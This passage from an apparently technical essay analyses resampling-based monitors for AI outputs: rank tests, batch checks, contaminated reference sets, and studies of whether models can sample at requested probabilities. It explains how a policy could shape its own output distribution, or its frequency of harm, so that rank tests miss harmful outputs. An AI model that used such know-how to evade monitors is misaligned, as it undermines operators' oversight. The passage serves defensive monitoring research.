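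| Offline likelihood ratio attack | Other models' scores on the same example | Same example, different training data | None of the models trained on the example |
| Neighbours | The same model's scores on similar examples | Approximate | The model didn't train on the neighbours |
| Resampling | More outputs from the same model | Exact | No general reason |

Of these methods, resampling provides the reference samples that best match the output being judged, but it has the weakest protection against contamination of those samples by the effect under test. In the offline membership inference attack, the researcher leaves the example out of the reference models' training data, so the effect can't appear in their scores. A researcher can't remove a harmful tendency from resamples this way, because resamples have to come from the same policy as the actual output.

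The detection rates don't carry over directly either. The likelihood ratio attack can catch 8.4% of members while flagging 0.1% of non-members, even if half of the examples are members. A monitor that flags an output only when it ranks above all 999 resamples flags about 0.1% of all outputs in that context, so it can catch 8.4% of harmful outputs only if they make up no more than about 1.2% of the total (0.001/0.084).

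A ship can also change which group of vessels it is judged against by reporting a false status, but it can't change how those vessels move. A language model under suspicion, however, generates every output in its own reference set.

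## How a policy could shape the distribution it is judged against

A model that generates its own reference set has only limited influence over its ranks. Each resample has the same context as the actual output, and nothing in that context marks which draw the operator will use, so the probability of a harmful output is the same in every draw. The model can produce a harmful actual output and harmless resamples only by luck. If it had a reason to avoid alarms, it could change only the shape of the whole distribution, such as how often harmful outputs appear in it.

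This holds only if the contexts match. The probabilities can differ if the resamples' instructions carry a later date or their tools are simulated. Generating all the outputs together and sending one at random prevents this, just as it guards against mismatched sampling software.

### One harmful output among twenty resamples

Suppose the policy produces a harmful output with probability p in some context. Suppose also that the judge gives all harmful outputs the same score, which is above the score of any harmless one. A harmful output then stands alone at the top only if all n resamples are harmless. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability

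(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows what this means for a harmful output with 20 resamples.

| Probability of harm, p | No resample is harmful, so the rank catches the output | At least one resample is harmful too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | about one in a million | nearly 100% |

Drawing more resamples lowers the figures in the middle column. With 99 resamples and p = 0.01, the rank catches 37% of harmful outputs instead of 82%, although the monitor also flags fewer harmless ones.

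The result is less extreme if harmful outputs have different scores, because the worst of them can still take first place. The batch of n + 1 outputs contains some harm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. The top output is then harmful, and it is the actual output one time in n + 1. Dividing by p gives the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches:

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹] / [(n + 1)p].

With 20 resamples, the chance of flagging a bad output is 91% if the policy produces bad outputs with probability p = 0.01, 42% at p = 0.1 and 10% at p = 0.5. The check flags a fixed one in 21 outputs, so when half of all outputs are bad, it can flag at most about 10% of the bad ones.

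In these formulas, p is the probability within one context, which can be very different from the overall rate. Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful. If the risk is the same in every context, using the rank catches at least 98% of the harmful outputs. If all the harm comes from one context in a thousand, where every output is harmful, using the rank is no better than chance. So an operator who knows only the overall rate can't tell how well ranks will work.

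### Checking the whole batch

In this model, whenever the rank misses a harmful output, at least one resample is also harmful, and a fixed threshold applied to all 21 outputs can flag them. In the office backdoor example, a threshold of 70 would flag eight of the ten outputs in the batch.

The rest of the batch is most useful when the judge is unreliable, because a reliable judge would catch the actual output on its own. Suppose the judge recognises each harmful output with probability r, independently of the others. It misses the actual output with probability 1 − r. Each resample is both harmful and recognisable with probability pr, so the judge finds nothing in the whole batch with probability

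(1 − r)(1 − pr)ⁿ.

A judge that recognises half of all harmful outputs has a 50% chance of finding harm when the actual output is harmful and it checks only that output. If it also checks 20 resamples, the chance rises to 55% at p = 0.01, 82% at p = 0.1 and 99.8% at p = 0.5. The batch check therefore gets stronger as harm becomes more frequent, while the rank gets weaker.

The batch can also reveal a harmful tendency before it does damage. At p = 0.1, a tenth of the outputs the operator sends are harmful, but 89% of batches contain at least one harmful output.

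Checking 21 outputs instead of one makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless output passes the threshold 0.1% of the time, about 2.1% of entirely harmless batches will contain one that does. Requiring two outputs to pass before raising an alarm lowers the false alarm rate to 0.02%. Any harmful output that the rank misses will still have at least one other harmful output in its batch.

Those false alarm figures assume that harmless outputs exceed the threshold independently, which is untrue when the context shifts. In the office, a batch check at a threshold of 50 would flag every security task. The threshold has to be above the scores of the highest-scoring harmless task. Alternatively, the judge could check for something specific, such as a backdoor in the code.

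The batch check also works with a monitor that stops at the first resample to score at least as high as the output. If the output is harmful and the judge ranks harm above everything else, that resample must be harmful too, so the operator can apply the absolute check to it alone without completing the batch. This shortcut is less reliable if the judge sometimes gives harmless outputs very high scores, because that resample may then be harmless.

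If the judge never recognises a certain kind of backdoor, r is zero and extra resamples don't help. Recognition is also unlikely to be independent across the batch, because outputs from one policy in one context tend to resemble each other. A judge that overlooks a flaw in one output may overlook it in all 21, which would make the 82% and 99.8% above too high. As with self-consistent errors, a second model helps only if it misses different flaws.

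### Contaminated reference sets in outlier detection

Statisticians have studied a milder version of this problem, in which a few outliers have entered a supposedly clean reference set by accident. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider a set of n₀ ordinary cases and n₁ outliers, such as legitimate card payments with some unnoticed fraud among them. If the intended false alarm rate is α, they prove that the actual rate is at most

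α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the contaminating outliers that score no higher than the alarm threshold.

For example, suppose there are 970 ordinary cases, 30 outliers and an intended rate of 5%. If all 30 outliers score above the threshold, F is zero and the bound is 2.1%. The outliers take up 30 of the roughly 50 places above the threshold, which leaves about 20 for ordinary cases. The monitor raises fewer false alarms than intended, but a new outlier has to reach a higher score to be flagged.

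The bound is below α only if F is less than 1 − α. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold when the detector is fairly accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. If the outliers tend to score lower than ordinary cases, contamination can raise the false alarm rate above α. Their assumption excludes a policy that benefits from a particular verdict, so the theorem does not protect a monitor against one.

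The experiments measured the loss of detection on six image datasets. The ordinary cases were CIFAR-10 photos, and the outliers came from other collections, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The intended false alarm rate was 1%.

| Outliers in the reference set | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate with the contaminated set | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Outliers caught with a perfectly clean set, relative to the contaminated one | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
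| Outliers caught after labelling 50 cases, relative to the contaminated set | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| False alarm rate after removing the top scores without labels | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Contamination of 5% therefore cut detection roughly in half. In the correction shown in the third row, someone labels the 50 highest-scoring reference cases and removes only the real outliers. This recovered most of the loss, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 1%. Removing the highest-scoring cases without checking them also discarded ordinary cases, which caused too many false alarms.

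Labelling 50 random cases and using only the clean ones didn't work at all, because 50 reference cases are too few for a 1% alarm rate.

A reviewer could correct a monitor's reference set in a similar way, by labeling the top-scoring resamples and removing the harmful ones. The reference set would then contain only harmless outputs, as in ordinary anomaly detection, and the test could catch more than a fixed share of harm.

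If many resamples are contaminated, however, few remain after the contaminated ones are removed. Removing seven backdoors from the office's nine resamples leaves two, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/3. The corrected rank hardly matters then, because the reviewer has already found seven harmful outputs.

### How well models match a requested probability

So far p has been free to take any value. A model that shaped its distribution on purpose would also need some control over p, and in most experiments models have controlled their own probabilities badly.

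The simplest test is to have a model simulate a biased coin. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. The models almost always answered "0" when the stated probability was just under 50% and "1" when it was just over 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 calls when the prompt asked for 45%. Raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

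Newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model was asked to choose between two letters with a given probability, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and a new conversation for every choice. On average, the models' choice frequencies differed from the requested probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points.

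A model that always picked the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points. The six models did slightly worse. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always picked the likelier letter, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 choices. For one open model, Qwen3.8, reasoning before the answer raised the error from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

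Models do no better on other distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve, making 1,000 separate calls for each distribution. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed only on a biased coin.

The models can often describe the correct distribution even when they fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to return one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It returned the first in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct 70% and 30%.

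In a security task, this failure would help an attacker. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If a model chose uniformly, an attacker who knew the frequencies would still succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls per model, the choices were so uneven that attacking the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

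Models get closer to the stated frequencies when they can see their earlier choices, but their sequences are too regular. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row with a record of the previous ones. At a stated probability of 50%, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would split evenly in only about 25% of sequences. Resamples from separate calls don't have such a record, so a model can't balance one against another.

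### What these failures mean for a monitor

If a harmful policy had the same step-like response, p would usually be close to 0 or 1. At 0 there is no harm to catch, and at 1 the whole batch is harmful, so the batch check is strongest. Intermediate values, where the rank and the batch check both help catch harm, would be hard for the model to produce deliberately.

An operator shouldn't rely on this, for three reasons. The first is that a harmful tendency can have an intermediate probability without any deliberate control. Because sampling is random, training can leave a model with a bad habit that appears in 1% of outputs. Many kinds of misbehaviour appear in deployment records at rates far below that. The experiments tested a different ability, which is whether models could follow an explicit request for a probability.

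Another reason is that the failures are not universal. With a random-number tool, Foster's six models had average errors of only 0.9 to 3.0 points, about what perfect sampling would produce by chance. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some frontier models can keep to even very low requested rates under certain conditions, so a safety argument that assumes models can't do this is already weak.

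Finally, training can improve the ability. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions. They compared training on the correct probability of every possible next token with training on numbers drawn from the requested distribution.

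They then tested the models on 12 families that were not in the training data. The error was the average distance between the models' numbers and the correct ones after sorting both, adjusted for the spread of each distribution. Both methods reduced it by a median factor of two to four, and the first needed only 189 training steps. But scores on grade-school maths problems fell substantially, and smaller models also tended to lose some general ability.

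### Ordinary loss of variety

Models can lose variety for ordinary reasons, so a batch of nearly identical outputs doesn't necessarily mean that a model has narrowed its distribution to avoid standing out. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. Without any intention to mislead, a model can fail to match a distribution stated in the prompt, as in the coin experiments, or it can give a narrow range of answers where many would be valid, such as writing the same kind of story every time.

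Much of the narrowing happens in *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model, which is trained to predict text, into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit and looked at the probability of each one. The assistant version put 97% of the probability on two digits, while the base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

Jang and colleagues followed the effect through the training of OLMo 2, whose developers published a version from each stage. They measured total variation distance, which is 0 when the model's output distribution matches the requested one and 1 when the two distributions have no outcomes in common. It was 0.24 for the base model and rose at every stage, to 0.44 for the final model.

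The loss of variety also affects ordinary writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that assistant models wrote less varied stories than base models, and that larger assistants mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method affected variety differently depending on the training data.

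Low variety gives a monitor many tied scores. If the output and all its resamples are identical and the judge scores them consistently, the rank p-value is 1 whether or not the output is harmful. If they differ only in a few words, the ranks mostly reflect noise in the judge's scores. A rare departure from a repeated harmless answer would still stand out clearly, so low variety hides only harm that the model repeats. Of the two tests, only an absolute check of the batch can find that harm.

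Identical resamples are also weak evidence of deliberate shaping. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as people they described. For 57% of the combinations of question and description they tested, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. If ordinary loss of variety makes resamples identical that often, and deliberate shaping always does, then seeing identical resamples multiplies the odds of deliberate shaping by only 1/0.57, or about 1.75.

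An operator could get better evidence by also measuring how varied the model's outputs are in harmless tasks of the same kind, or how varied an earlier version's outputs were. If the outputs are narrow only where the model has an opportunity to do harm, ordinary loss of variety is a less likely explanation. But variety also differs between harmless tasks, so the operator would need many contexts to know what is normal.

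Raising the temperature for the resamples alone would make them more varied, but they would no longer be exchangeable with the actual output. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it changes the policy that produces both. Baldelli and colleagues gave their models each open-ended request, such as naming a random city, 100 times. Training Qwen3-14B on the correct token probabilities raised its share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. But the same training also makes a model better at producing outputs at a requested rate, so the operator would get more informative resamples from a model with more control over its own distribution.
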